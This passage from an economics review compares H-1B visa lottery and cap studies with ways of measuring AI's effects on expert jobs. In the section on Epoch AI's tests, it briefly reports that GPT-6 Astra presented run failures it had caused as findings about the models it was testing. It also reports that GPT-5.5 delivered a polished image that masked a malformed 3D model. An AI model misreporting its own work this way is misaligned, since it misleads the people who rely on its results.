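Some losing firms hired another immigrant instead. Winning led firms to employ more young Indian graduates but fewer Canadians and Mexicans, who can work in the United States on a separate visa outside the lottery. For a firm that would have hired such a substitute, winning left the number of immigrants unchanged but let it hire the person it wanted and saved it a second search. If that helped the firm grow and hire natives, the division wrongly counts the gain as an effect of employing more immigrants.

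Another possibility is that the visa worker arrived and the firm then kept or hired fewer other immigrants. The firm would then have one more visa worker, perhaps 0.7 fewer other immigrants and 0.1 more native graduates. The effect on native graduates would be 0.1 per visa worker, and dividing by the net gain of 0.3 immigrants would more than triple it. The data cannot separate the three cases, so 0.1 per lottery win is the safer number to quote.

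### An estimate of σ

Mahajan and colleagues also used their results to estimate σ. They compared immigrants and natives who resemble typical H-1B workers, meaning graduates aged 25 to 40 with less than three years at the firm. Winning every petition raised a firm's employment of such immigrants by about 6.4 per cent and lowered its employment of such natives by about 1.5 per cent. They put the ratio of these two changes into a version of the crowd-out formula that also includes workers without degrees, and took η to be 2.92, a typical value from research on trade in differentiated products. This gave a σ of 4.3, which is greater than η and so is consistent with the small fall in employment among the most similar natives.

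The 1.5 per cent fall, however, is smaller than its own standard error. If the true change were zero, the same formula would give a σ of about 2.2. The 95 per cent interval extends to a fall of 4.8 per cent, which is more than even perfect substitutes would produce. The lottery shows only how employment responded, so the estimate of σ also depends on the chosen model and the assumed η. If η were 5, the same employment figures would imply a σ between 7 and 8.

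### Workers already at the firm

A firm's headcount can hold steady even if some of its workers lose out. Mahajan and colleagues therefore followed everyone who worked in 2006 at a participating firm with fewer than 100 employees, including those who later left. They compared people at firms that won the lottery with similar people at firms that lost.

| Group in 2006 | Change in wages | Change in chance of staying at the firm |
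|---|---|---|
| Immigrant graduates up to 40, under three years at the firm | +5.0% | no clear change |
| Native graduates up to 40, under three years at the firm | +4.1% | no clear change |
| Native graduates up to 40, longer at the firm | −5.4% | −3.6 percentage points |
| Workers without a degree | +3.1% | no clear change |

Wages fell for young natives who had been at the firm for some years, which suggests that the newcomers competed with established junior staff more than with other recent recruits. These natives were about 4 per cent of all the workers studied, while workers without degrees were 56 per cent. Wages did not clearly change for graduates over 40 or for younger immigrants who had been at the firm longer. Recent recruits may have learned from the newcomers, or moved up when more senior people left.

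Like any comparison of winners with losers, this one misses whatever the 65,000 new visa workers did to the pay of programmers everywhere.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results are easiest to compare as changes in total staff, including the visa worker. At firms with up to ten employees, the last-day lotteries imply that a win changed total staff by about −0.5 workers (interval −1.15 to 0.11), while in the census records a win added one worker (0.35 to 1.66). These intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Across firms of all sizes, both intervals are wide and overlap.

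Mahajan and colleagues mainly point to differences between the firms. In the August 2005 draw, 63 per cent of participants had obtained at least one H-1B worker earlier in the season, and the average was almost 19. In April 2007 no participant had obtained any, since every ordinary petition went into the draw. A firm's first foreign engineer may make a new project possible, while its twentieth may do work that someone else would have done. Demand was also higher in 2007, so firms may have had more trouble finding other workers.

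This explanation is plausible, and the quasi-lottery in the tax records gives it some support. Crowd-out there was smaller than in the last-day draws, and the estimate for all firms implies that a win adds 0.36 to total staff. The interval around that estimate includes the 0.83 from the census records. But in the last-day draws, Doran and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between firms that had filed earlier petitions and firms that had not. If the first visa worker mattered far more than later ones, a difference should have appeared, although a sample of this size could have missed it.

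The studies differ even when they analyse the same draw, so part of the disagreement must come from how they measure wins. For April 2007 and firms with up to ten employees, the tax records imply that a win adds about 0.2 employees, and the census records imply 1. Doran and colleagues had exact records of winners and losers for the last-day draws, but for 2007 they relied on the Department of Labor forms with much less filtering. Filtering has its own weakness. If a small firm filed one form in March, lost a customer and never sent the petition, it looks like a firm that lost the draw, and its later decline makes the benefit of winning look larger than it was. The filter doesn't remove such a firm because a single loss is common.

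Mahajan and colleagues tested whether the missing records from 2007 could explain their result. Firms with high and low win rates had grown at similar rates before the draw and during the weeks between the form and the petition. They also repeated the analysis for the 2020 lotteries, for which the agency kept records of the losers. Winning firms again employed more immigrant graduates and were more likely to survive, and the number of native graduates they employed did not change significantly. This replication covers only the short run, because the worker records end five quarters after the new employees could start. Still, it makes it unlikely that the missing records produced the whole result.

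Firm closures may explain part of the remaining difference between the two studies. Mahajan and colleagues count a closed firm as having no employees, so when a visa keeps a firm open, its staff add to the estimated effect of winning. Doran and colleagues found no effect on survival, and their estimates for the median firm are little affected by the few firms that close or grow rapidly. Their averages for firms of all sizes are too imprecise to settle the question. One is a loss of 12 other workers per visa, with an interval from a loss of 66 to a gain of 41.

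The last-day draws are the cleaner experiment, but the census records show much more accurately who joined and left each firm. The two studies largely agree about native graduates, since neither found that visa workers replace them one for one. They disagree mainly about whether firms that gain a visa worker grow at all. Neither follows the people a winning firm did not hire, who may have found work elsewhere.

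### A lottery for low-skilled workers

Clemens and Lewis studied the H-2B lottery, in which the government randomises between firms. This avoids the problem with large employers. They surveyed 472 firms that won or lost in 2021 and 2022, reaching them through trade associations in fields such as landscaping, travelling amusements and seafood. Before the survey, they published the tests they would run and the results they expected, so they could not choose the most striking results afterwards.

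Losing the lottery cut a firm's low-skilled foreign staff by almost half. Each 1 per cent reduction in those workers lowered revenue by about 0.2 per cent and investment by 1.5 to 2.1 per cent. By that estimate, a typical losing firm lost about an eighth of its revenue. Firms did not replace the missing workers with Americans, whose employment stayed the same or fell slightly, by 0.06 to 0.19 per cent for each 1 per cent fewer foreign workers. In rural areas, American employment fell by 0.61 per cent for the same reduction.

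Clemens and Lewis estimate σ at between 0.8 and 2.2, well below the 4.3 for graduates. σ depends on whom a firm can actually hire for the job. Almost anyone could in principle mow lawns, but if few Americans apply for seasonal work far from home, foreign workers do not replace them, and without a crew the firm also has less work for its American staff. Although few people can program, a graduate on an H-1B may compete with many native graduates for the same post. The σ for graduates is so uncertain, however, that the gap may be smaller than it looks. The survey also covers only firms that answered, although Clemens and Lewis found no sign that this distorted the results.

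### Lotteries since 2026

Researchers will have to analyse future H-1B draws differently because the Department of Homeland Security now gives each worker between one and four entries, depending on the offered wage. If a single entry had a 15 per cent chance, for example, four entries would give a worker a chance of about 48 per cent. To calculate the number of wins expected by chance, researchers must multiply the number of candidates at each wage level by the odds at that level, then add the results. Employers can also improve their odds by offering more pay, so the lottery may influence the wages they offer.

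The $100,000 fee on H-1B visas affects which workers firms enter in the lottery. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reported in September that a federal judge had ruled the fee illegal in June and blocked the government from collecting it, and that an appeals court was reviewing the decision. The fee does not apply to foreigners already in the country on student visas, so employers who fear having to pay it have a reason to enter foreign graduates of American universities instead of recruiting abroad. A firm that loses the draw for such a graduate can often keep employing them for a while under the work permission that comes with a student visa. Winning and losing firms would then differ little at first, and a study of the first year would find a small effect even if the visa mattered a great deal later.

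Large outsourcing companies' registrations have reportedly fallen by 92 per cent (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*, 2026). In the last-day draws of 2005 and 2006, crowd-out looked somewhat larger among firms in industries that supply temporary support staff, though the difference was not statistically significant. A new lottery would include fewer of these firms and give more weight to high salaries, so it could show less crowd-out than those draws did, even if visa workers affected each kind of firm exactly as before.

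## Changes in visa caps and other sudden inflows of experts

When a firm wins visas in the lottery, the engineers it turns down may find work at another firm nearby, so comparing firms cannot show what happens to natives across a whole local labour market. Economists compare cities instead. Lotteries are of little use for this, because wins and losses nearly cancel out across a city's many firms. But Congress has also changed the number of visas several times, and those changes were far larger than any that luck in a lottery could produce.

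### The rise and fall of the cap

Employers first used up the original 65,000 visas in 1997. Technology companies complained that they could not find enough skilled staff, and Congress passed laws in 1998 and 2000 that raised the cap for a few years at a time. Congress let the increases lapse after the technology slump of the early 2000s.

| Fiscal years | Cap on new H-1B visas |
|---|---|
| Up to 1998 | 65,000 |
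| 1999 and 2000 | 115,000 |
| 2001 to 2003 | 195,000 |
| 2004 | 65,000 |
| Since 2005 | 65,000, plus 20,000 for holders of American master's or higher degrees |

The number of visas changed less than the cap did. During the slump employers asked for fewer than 195,000 a year, so the 2004 cut removed many unused places. From 2001 universities and non-profit research organisations could also hire outside the cap. Kerr and Lincoln (2010), in *The Supply Side of Innovation*, therefore used a demographic estimate of the number of H-1B workers in the country each year, which grew quickly in the late 1990s and then levelled off. They calculated that 65,000 extra visas would add about 1.2 per cent to the American science and engineering workforce, a little under half of its growth in a normal year.

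### Comparing cities by their dependence on the visa

The cap is national, so a change in it affects every city, but some much more than others. A shift-share design uses that difference. It predicts the size of the effect on each city by multiplying the city's earlier dependence on the visa (the share) by the national change (the shift).

Imagine two cities, Northport and Southport, with 10,000 programmers each, and suppose that the government cuts the number of visas by two-thirds.

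| | Northport | Southport |
|---|---|---|
| New visa workers a year before the cut | 600 | 60 |
| Predicted loss of visa workers a year | 400 | 40 |
| Native programmers added in the year after the cut | 100 | 280 |

Northport loses 360 more visa workers than Southport and adds 180 fewer native workers. The estimate is 180 ÷ 360 = 0.5 native jobs lost for each missing visa worker, so the visa workers look like complements. The comparison leaves out any effect the cut had equally on both cities, which economists call the missing intercept.

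With hundreds of cities and many years, researchers make the same comparison with a regression:

outcome in a city and year = city effect + year effect + β × (city's dependence × log of the national number of visa workers)

The city effect absorbs lasting differences between cities, and the year effect absorbs anything that happens to all cities at once. β measures how much more the outcome changes in dependent cities than in others when the number of visa workers rises or falls.

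The calculation for Northport is right only if native employment in the two cities would have grown at the same pace without the cut. One defence is that a city's earlier dependence is unrelated to how its native employment would otherwise have changed later. If so, it doesn't matter why Congress moved the cap. The other defence is that changes in the cap were as good as random. Dependent cities could then have their own trends, because increases and cuts would fall in both good and bad years, and the trends would average out over many changes.

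Both defences are weak when the dependent places are technology centres. San Francisco is the most dependent city by one of Kerr and Lincoln's measures, and Boston and Raleigh-Durham also rank high. Such cities grow faster than others in a technology boom and suffer more in a slump, so dependence does predict later growth. Congress did not act at random either. It raised the cap during the dot-com boom, partly in response to industry lobbying, and it changed the cap too few times for other influences to average out. During the boom, San Francisco would have gained both visa workers and native engineers even if neither group affected the other. The city effect does not solve this, because it removes only constant differences between cities.

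The error can go in either direction. If Northport's firms were still shedding staff after a crash, the city might have fallen 180 native jobs behind Southport even without the cut, in which case the cut had no effect on native employment. If Northport was recovering and would have added 180 more native jobs than Southport, the cut reduced native employment by 360 jobs, one for every missing visa worker.

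### Patents and native engineers

Kerr and Lincoln studied 281 American cities from 1995 to 2007. Patent records do not give an inventor's nationality, so they inferred likely ethnicity from names, counting a Gupta as Indian and a Wang as Chinese. They used inventors with Anglo-Saxon names, who account for about 70 per cent of domestic patents, as a proxy for natives.

When the national number of H-1B workers grew by 10 per cent, patents by Indian and Chinese inventors grew by 1 to 4 per cent more for each additional standard deviation of a city's dependence on them. Total patents grew by 0.3 to 0.7 per cent more. Patents by inventors with Anglo-Saxon names rose slightly in the simplest comparison, but the rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero once Kerr and Lincoln controlled for regional trends and each city's mix of technologies. In state-level household survey data, employment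 of non-citizen immigrant scientists and engineers grew by 3 to 4 per cent more per standard deviation of dependence, while the employment, pay and unemployment of natives in these fields did not clearly change.

Immigrants added to invention mostly through their own work. They did not noticeably displace native inventors or make them much more productive. But Doran and colleagues found in the last-day lotteries that each visa a small firm won reduced its other employment by about 1.5 workers. Both results can be right because some of the workers a firm does without are foreigners and others find work elsewhere in the city.

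Kerr and Lincoln ran several tests to check whether technology centres might be driving their results. They measured dependence again using the 1990 census, which predates the boom. They left out computer patents, and then the most dependent cities. They also sorted cities into five groups by dependence and found effects in the second and third groups too, where firms have little influence on Congress. The broad pattern held each time, although the estimates were usually smaller.

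They also ran a placebo test, looking for an effect in Canadian cities, where there should be none. These cities employ many Indian and Chinese inventors in similar industries, but the American cap does not apply there. If worldwide trends in technology or migration had produced the American results, Canadian cities with many foreign scientists should have shown the same pattern, but they did not. The main worry is a boom that was stronger in San Francisco than in Toronto, which this test cannot detect.

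A more serious weakness is timing. Kerr and Lincoln checked whether patents rose before, during or after a change in the number of visa workers, and the answer depended on the years and specification they chose. If the visas caused the patents, the patents should not have risen first, but the data were not enough to tell whether they did.

### Native wages since 1990

Peri, Shih and Sparber (2014), in *Foreign STEM Workers and Native Wages and Employment in U.S. Cities*, used the 1980 census to measure where foreign workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) had settled before the H-1B visa existed and before most of the computer boom. Immigrants tend to go where others from their country live, so old settlements help to predict where new visa holders will go.

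The prediction is calculated for each nationality and then summed. Suppose a city had 100 Indian and 50 Chinese STEM workers in 1980, and visas have since quadrupled the number of Indian STEM workers nationwide and tripled the number of Chinese ones. The city's predicted number is 100 × 4 + 50 × 3 = 550, regardless of how its own economy has changed. Peri and colleagues made this calculation for 14 groups of countries and 219 cities. They then estimated the effect on natives between 1990 and 2010 using only the growth in foreign STEM workers that the prediction explained.

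Where foreign STEM workers increased by one percentage point of a city's total employment, wages grew by 7 to 8 percentage points more for native graduates and 3 to 4 points more for natives without a degree. Native employment did not change significantly, perhaps because higher rents absorbed about half of the graduates' gain and made the city less attractive to move to. One percentage point is a very large increase, since foreign STEM workers grew nationally by only about 0.65 per cent of total employment over the two decades. Peri and colleagues calculated that this growth raised native graduates' wages by about 4.6 per cent, roughly a third of their total wage growth.

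That is a large effect for so few people. Part of it may be real, because engineers create technology that other workers use. But one would see much the same effect if the cities where foreign engineers lived in 1980 happened to be the ones that later gained most from computers. Peri and colleagues tested this by controlling for the growth predicted by each city's 1980 industries, dropping the five cities with the most STEM workers, and leaving out Indian workers, who are mostly in computing. The wage effect remained. The predicted inflow was also unrelated to the growth of native graduates' wages in the 1970s. That last check is weaker than it looks, since a city with ordinary wage growth in the 1970s may still have been well placed for the computer boom of the 1990s.

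Cities with many native STEM workers in 1980 were often centres of older industries, such as nuclear production in Richland, Washington, or office machines in Rochester, New York. Foreign STEM workers lived in somewhat different places, so their presence may identify cities that suited the new computer industry better, though it does not simply identify cities full of scientists.

### Lotteries and exempt employers

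In the lotteries of April 2007 and April 2008, chance decided which visa applications succeeded, so a city's bad luck should be unrelated to its technology industry. Peri, Shih and Sparber (2015), in *Foreign and Native Skilled Workers*, used this to compare 238 cities. For each city, they divided the number of computer workers whom employers had requested but not received by the city's employment in computer jobs before the lotteries.

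A year after the second lottery, cities had about 0.7 fewer foreign and 0.2 fewer native graduates in computer jobs for each refused permit. Native wages barely changed. This suggests that visa workers complement native programmers, but most of the evidence doesn't come from the lotteries' random selection.

About 42 per cent of permit requests succeeded nationally, so a city whose employers requested 1,000 permits could expect 420. If it received 400, it was short by 600 workers, 580 because its employers had asked for so many and 20 because of bad luck. Across all cities, the standard deviation of the expected shortage was about 10 per cent of computer employment, compared with 0.8 per cent for the part due to luck. When Peri and colleagues separated the two, the loss of native jobs came from the expected shortage. Their estimates of the effect of bad luck were too imprecise to be informative,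 except perhaps in the 30 most rationed cities, where bad luck appeared to reduce the number of foreign workers and its estimated effect on natives was negative but not significant.

The expected shortage is a shift-share measure, since it multiplies a city's demand for visa workers by the national rate of refusal. It has the same problem as the others, and native employment was already correlated with it before the lotteries. Peri and colleagues controlled for the earlier trend, which helps if that trend would have continued unchanged. That is a strong assumption, because a financial crisis began between the lotteries and the years in which they measured the outcome.

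*The effect of the H-1B quota on the employment and selection* (Mayda, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) compares groups of workers and employers instead of cities. The 2004 quota cut applied to companies but not to universities and non-profit research organisations, and to new visas but not to renewals. The paper therefore takes three differences: before against after the cut, companies against exempt employers, and new visa workers against existing ones.

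In an invented example, new visa hires fall by 60 per cent at companies and 10 per cent at universities after a cut in the visa cap, a gap of 50 points. Companies may also have had a worse year than universities. If renewals fall by 15 per cent at companies and 5 per cent at universities, a worse year accounts for about 10 points of the gap and the cut explains the remaining 40. The method fails if the cut also affects the comparison groups, for example if companies that cannot hire new visa workers try harder to keep the ones they have.

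Mayda and colleagues found that the cut in the H-1B cap significantly reduced companies' hiring of new H-1B workers, while their employment of similar natives did not change. Companies evidently did not fill the gap with natives, but they also did not lose native jobs, whereas Peri and colleagues found such losses in cities.

Companies may have failed to replace the missing workers because no suitable natives were looking for work. Raux, in *Recruitment Competition and Labor Demand for High-Skilled Foreign Workers*, tested part of this explanation with American data for 2010 to 2019. Where start-ups advertised more jobs, other employers competing for the same staff applied to hire more H-1B workers. A one-standard-deviation rise in start-up advertisements increased the number of H-1B positions these employers applied for by about 8 per cent, and only in computer occupations. Raux used investment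 in the start-ups to separate the effect of their hiring from that of general local growth. If employers turn to visas mainly when natives are scarce, studies of the H-1B programme describe labour markets in which displacement is least likely. An equally large inflow during a slump might displace more natives.

### Soviet mathematicians and German chemists

Congress changes the visa cap with the American labour market in mind, but political events abroad have sometimes sent experts to the United States for reasons unrelated to its economy. Economists have studied two such inflows and reached apparently opposite conclusions about their effect on Americans.

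*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studies the more recent of the two. From the 1930s, Soviet mathematicians published almost only in Soviet journals, and the authorities opened their letters to foreign colleagues. The two countries came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers in integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians then emigrated, many of them to the United States. Using records of every mathematics paper published over 70 years, Borjas and Doran compared Americans whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not.

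After 1992, Americans in overlapping fields published less than their earlier careers predicted. They became less likely to write a highly successful paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, so total output in the United States did not rise much.

Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), studied chemists who fled to the United States after the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the fields of other German chemists. Émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow in America anyway, so the economists also predicted the affected fields from the work that dismissed chemists had done before 1933, and still found a substantial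 rise in American invention.

The studies' findings on established experts differ less than these results suggest. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found that the émigré chemists raised patenting by drawing new researchers into their fields, not by making existing inventors more productive. Borjas and Doran measured mainly what happened to established mathematicians. The typical incumbent did not gain in either case. Researchers still need to explain why American chemistry attracted more people and produced more, while American mathematics produced about the same amount with different authors.

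The length of the studies may be part of the answer. Moser, Voena and Waldinger followed patents until 1970, long enough for the émigrés' recruits to train and make careers. Borjas and Doran had less than 20 years of data after the Soviet collapse, but they still found an effect on the next generation. Students of the émigrés were more productive over their careers than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style fields lost more productivity than the émigrés' students gained.

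The same finding shows that the Soviet mathematicians brought new knowledge, so a lack of it cannot explain why total output stayed flat. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, told the New York Times in 1990 that contact with Soviet visitors had been "fantastic". But this kind of knowledge may reach only a few people. In earlier research on Germany, Waldinger found that doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left, but the remaining colleagues did not become less productive. If experts learn mostly from those they work with closely, a newcomer helps a handful of students and co-authors and competes with everyone else in the field.

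How much competition from the newcomers harmed Americans depended on whether the field could grow. Universities employ a limited number of mathematicians, and journals print a limited number of pages. If sales cannot rise when an input becomes more plentiful, there is no scale effect and η is zero. The crowd-out formula for a rationed input then gives exactly one native displaced for each equally valuable newcomer, for any σ above zero. That fits the Soviet case, in which the émigrés' output roughly equalled what the Americans lost. Chemists worked under no such limit, because a company can open another laboratory if it expects a new compound to sell, and the patent office does not cap the number of patents it grants. Two episodes cannot prove this explanation, and they differ in other ways too. For example, a world war raised the demand for chemicals, although it presumably also helped the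 fields that no émigré entered.

Borjas and Doran found some support for it by comparing countries. Countries that received few émigrés had little new competition for university posts, but their mathematicians still competed with Soviet authors for space in international journals. They concluded that both kinds of competition had reduced mathematicians' output. Newcomers can therefore reduce an expert's output even if no local employer hires them. The same could happen to mathematicians at a university that buys no AI, if colleagues elsewhere use it to take up more of the space in journals.

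## What corresponds to a visa in the case of AI

Each H-1B visa covers a single named worker, so the visas are easy to count. In studies of AI, the nearest equivalent is access to a particular AI system, such as a licence, an account or a place in a restricted programme.

| | H-1B visa | Access to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | Permission to employ one named foreigner | Anything from an assistant that answers questions to a system that completes whole projects |
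| Who receives it | An employer | A company, a team or a single worker |
| What limits the supply | Congress's cap | Computing capacity, the supplier's own rules and sometimes a government |
| Take-up | Almost 0.9 approved visas per lottery win, but only about 0.3 more immigrant graduates on the staff | Varies widely: some people with a licence never use it, and some without one use another product |
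| Price | At least the going wage, plus fees | A subscription, or a charge that grows with use |
| How many can use one unit | Normally one employer | Any number, until computing capacity runs out |
| What those without it do instead | Hire a native or another immigrant, or leave the post empty | Buy a rival system, use an older model or wait |
| How stable it is | The same person for three years, often longer | A new model may replace the old one within months |

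### A tool for an expert or an additional worker

A law firm can give its lawyers software that finds precedents and suggests wording. The lawyers still handle and sign every contract, but they complete more of them. The firm can also send a client's instructions to a system that returns a finished contract. Suppliers sell both as AI, and the same model may power both. Only the system that returns finished contracts resembles an immigrant lawyer, because it adds to the number of producers instead of making the existing lawyers more productive.

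The conditions under which the firm hires more lawyers also differ. Suppose that lawyers' pay is the firm's only cost and that the tool is almost free. If the tool lets each lawyer draft 1 per cent more contracts, the firm needs about 1 per cent fewer lawyers for its old workload. Each contract also costs 1 per cent less, and if the firm lowers its price to match, it sells η per cent more. Therefore

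% change in lawyers = (η − 1) × % rise in contracts per lawyer

With η at 1.5, a tool that raises each lawyer's output by 10 per cent leads the firm to employ about 5 per cent more lawyers. A system that delivers finished contracts leads the firm to employ more lawyers only if η exceeds σ, as in the example of the tax firm, and σ is high if clients find the system's contracts as good as a lawyer's. So a successful trial of an AI assistant is poor evidence of how a system that works alone will affect jobs, even if both use the same model.

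Law and custom also help determine whether AI works as a tool or autonomously, which *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) defines as being able to solve a problem without any human action. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 some models beat radiologists on certain tests. Yet Garicano reports that demand and pay for radiologists have never been higher. Hospitals keep a doctor involved in every case because real patients vary more than test images do and someone has to bear legal responsibility.

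Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs, go through screening and compete with people for posts. The arrival of AI raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 70 per cent of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs as much as a person. At the higher price, firms dismiss nobody but give AI the posts that people would otherwise have filled. Cheaper AI raises unemployment less because it lets firms expand (the scale effect). These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast, but they show that cheaper AI is not necessarily worse for human workers.

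### How much finished work AI can deliver

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can do a hired freelancer's work. It contains 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly for clients on online freelance platforms, across 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean cost was about $633. An AI system receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

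In October 2025 the best system reached 2.5 per cent. By about mid-2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November its successor Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the best competing model at about 21 per cent. Some of the rise came from better working conditions. For the 2026 round the Center for AI Safety gave each system a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised the first one's drafts. Employers can provide these things too, so the higher scores are the ones that matter for jobs, but the models themselves improved less than the scores suggest.

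The index covers only part of what an expert does, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require physical work or conversation with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the remaining tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI can take over a profession.

Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, also tested AI on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 per cent of the group's standards for its employees, and that every piece of work would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Hong (2026)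 found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard. But Epoch AI now partly automates the making of basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right at the first attempt. AI can therefore replace a worker in one task while only assisting in another.

Someone also has to check finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and found that it accepted 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted about 6 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client without the right software and some training might have accepted it. AI that delivers finished work may therefore still leave jobs for experts who can judge it, though probably fewer than doing the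 work used to require.

AI can cost nearly as much as a human for this work. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, while freelancers charged a median of $200. Many projects presumably cost less than the $150 limit. Prices are also falling, and Anthropic charges a fifth less for the same amount of text with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

### Robots, immigrants and imports

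Economists have already studied industrial robots the way they study immigrants, as newcomers to an industry's workforce. In *From Immigrants to Robots* (2019), George Borjas and Richard Freeman estimated the robots' effects from the number shipped to American industries, mainly in manufacturing, between 1996 and 2016. One more robot reduced an industry's employment and wages by about as much as two or three more workers would have, and by as much as three or four for some groups. One more immigrant had a far smaller effect. Robots were still too few to affect American wages and employment much overall, but Borjas and Freeman warned that this could change if their numbers kept growing exponentially.

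The study is the closest precedent for AI that works alone, but it has two weaknesses that an AI version would share. First, industries choose how many robots to buy, and one under pressure to cut costs may buy robots and shed workers for the same reason. The comparison would then count all the lost jobs as an effect of the robots. Second, one robot may do the work of two or three people, in which case it is no worse for workers than the same amount of human labour. A unit of AI is even harder to define, since nobody counts shipments of it.

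Some economists prefer to compare AI with imports from China, which put many American factory workers out of work in the 2000s. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "the AI shock is following the same playbook", as Fortune (2026) reported. This comparison suits freelancers well, because when a client sends a design job to an AI system, the freelancer loses a customer to an outside supplier, just as a shoe factory did when shops switched to Chinese shoes.

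The comparison with Chinese imports fits experts with an employer less well, because the employer can use AI itself. David Autor, who helped coin the term "China shock", made this point in remarks published by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. He said American firms experienced the imports purely as tougher competition, while AI can raise their productivity, which makes it attractive to firms but may make it more disruptive for workers. Since firms decide how much AI to use and how many people to employ alongside it, immigration is the better guide to their choices.

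Exposure to AI is also spread more evenly across places than exposure to Chinese imports was. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* measures how exposed each local labour market in the United States was to Chinese imports and how much of its work AI could do. The ten areas most exposed to imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. Researchers measured the harm from imports by comparing hard-hit towns with others, but the same comparison would reveal little about AI because areas differ so little in their exposure to it.

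The Economic Innovation Group expects AI to do less lasting harm than Chinese imports did, because the workers most exposed to AI are better educated and better paid. In the industries hit hardest by those imports, the best-paid third of workers lost almost no earnings over the following 16 years, while the worst-paid third lost more than a year's earnings. But the well-paid workers avoided losses by moving to other firms and industries, which may be harder if AI can do their work there as well.

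### Where the likeness breaks down

A visa adds one person to a firm. Access to AI has no fixed size, because a firm can run as many copies as it will pay for. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand other AI agents on one job. With identical licences, one firm may use AI for ten projects and another for ten thousand, so researchers need to measure how much each firm uses, for example by its spending or the number of finished projects. A better model can also reach every customer on the same day, and comparing customers cannot detect an effect that they all share.

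Firms in the comparison group can also buy AI. Suppose a supplier allocates access to Fable 5.2 by lottery and the losing firms use GPT-6 Astra instead. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completes about 41 per cent of projects and GPT-6 Astra about 21 per cent. Comparing winners with losers then gives the effect of moving from 21 to 41 per cent, which may be much smaller than the effect of having AI at all. Dividing by the difference in take-up between the two groups corrects for losers who obtain Fable 5.2 elsewhere, but not for losers who use a weaker system, because they have received part of the treatment.

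AI also changes during a study, whereas an H-1B engineer followed for three years is the same person with more experience. If a study had begun with Fable 5 in the middle of 2026, Anthropic would have released two successors by November, and the score on the index would have risen from 15.8 to 41.3 per cent. AI might help experts at the lower level and replace them at the higher one, much as bank tellers first gained from automation and later lost. An average over the whole period could then show no effect, even though AI had first helped experts and later replaced them.

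An immigrant spends much of their wage locally, on rent, food and haircuts, which creates work for other people. Comparisons between cities count these jobs. AI earns no wage, and a firm's payments for it go to the supplier and to the owners of chips and data centres, who may live far away. If AI and an immigrant did the same work for the same money, the immigrant would probably add more jobs to the city. The price of AI can also fall far below an expert's wage, while the visa's wage rule prevents this for immigrants' pay.

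A firm may gain by waiting for the next AI model, whereas employers seldom postpone hiring an engineer because they expect next year's engineers to be much better. Waiting can bias a comparison between firms with access to AI and firms without it. Suppose a lottery gives some firms an AI tool, and after a year each of them employs one lawyer fewer because of it. The losing firms expect to get the tool soon, so when one of their lawyers retires, they do not hire a replacement. Both groups have lost one lawyer per firm, and the comparison shows no effect.

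### Where AI is rationed

A visa cap is useful to researchers because some employers who want a visa and would pay the full price still go without. Most AI systems are available to anyone willing to pay, so the firms without AI are mainly the ones that did not want it. Researchers can find experiments like the visa cap in AI only where something other than price decides who gets it.

Computing capacity is the most general limit. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe shortages of the chips that run AI and of the memory those chips need. If suppliers respond by raising prices, every customer faces the same increase and nobody is left out by chance. Usage limits are more like a visa cap, because they stop customers from using more even at the posted price. But the heaviest users are the ones who reach a limit, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading.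 When a supplier suddenly tightens its limits, researchers can compare people by how heavily they used the system before, as Kerr and Lincoln did with cities and visas.

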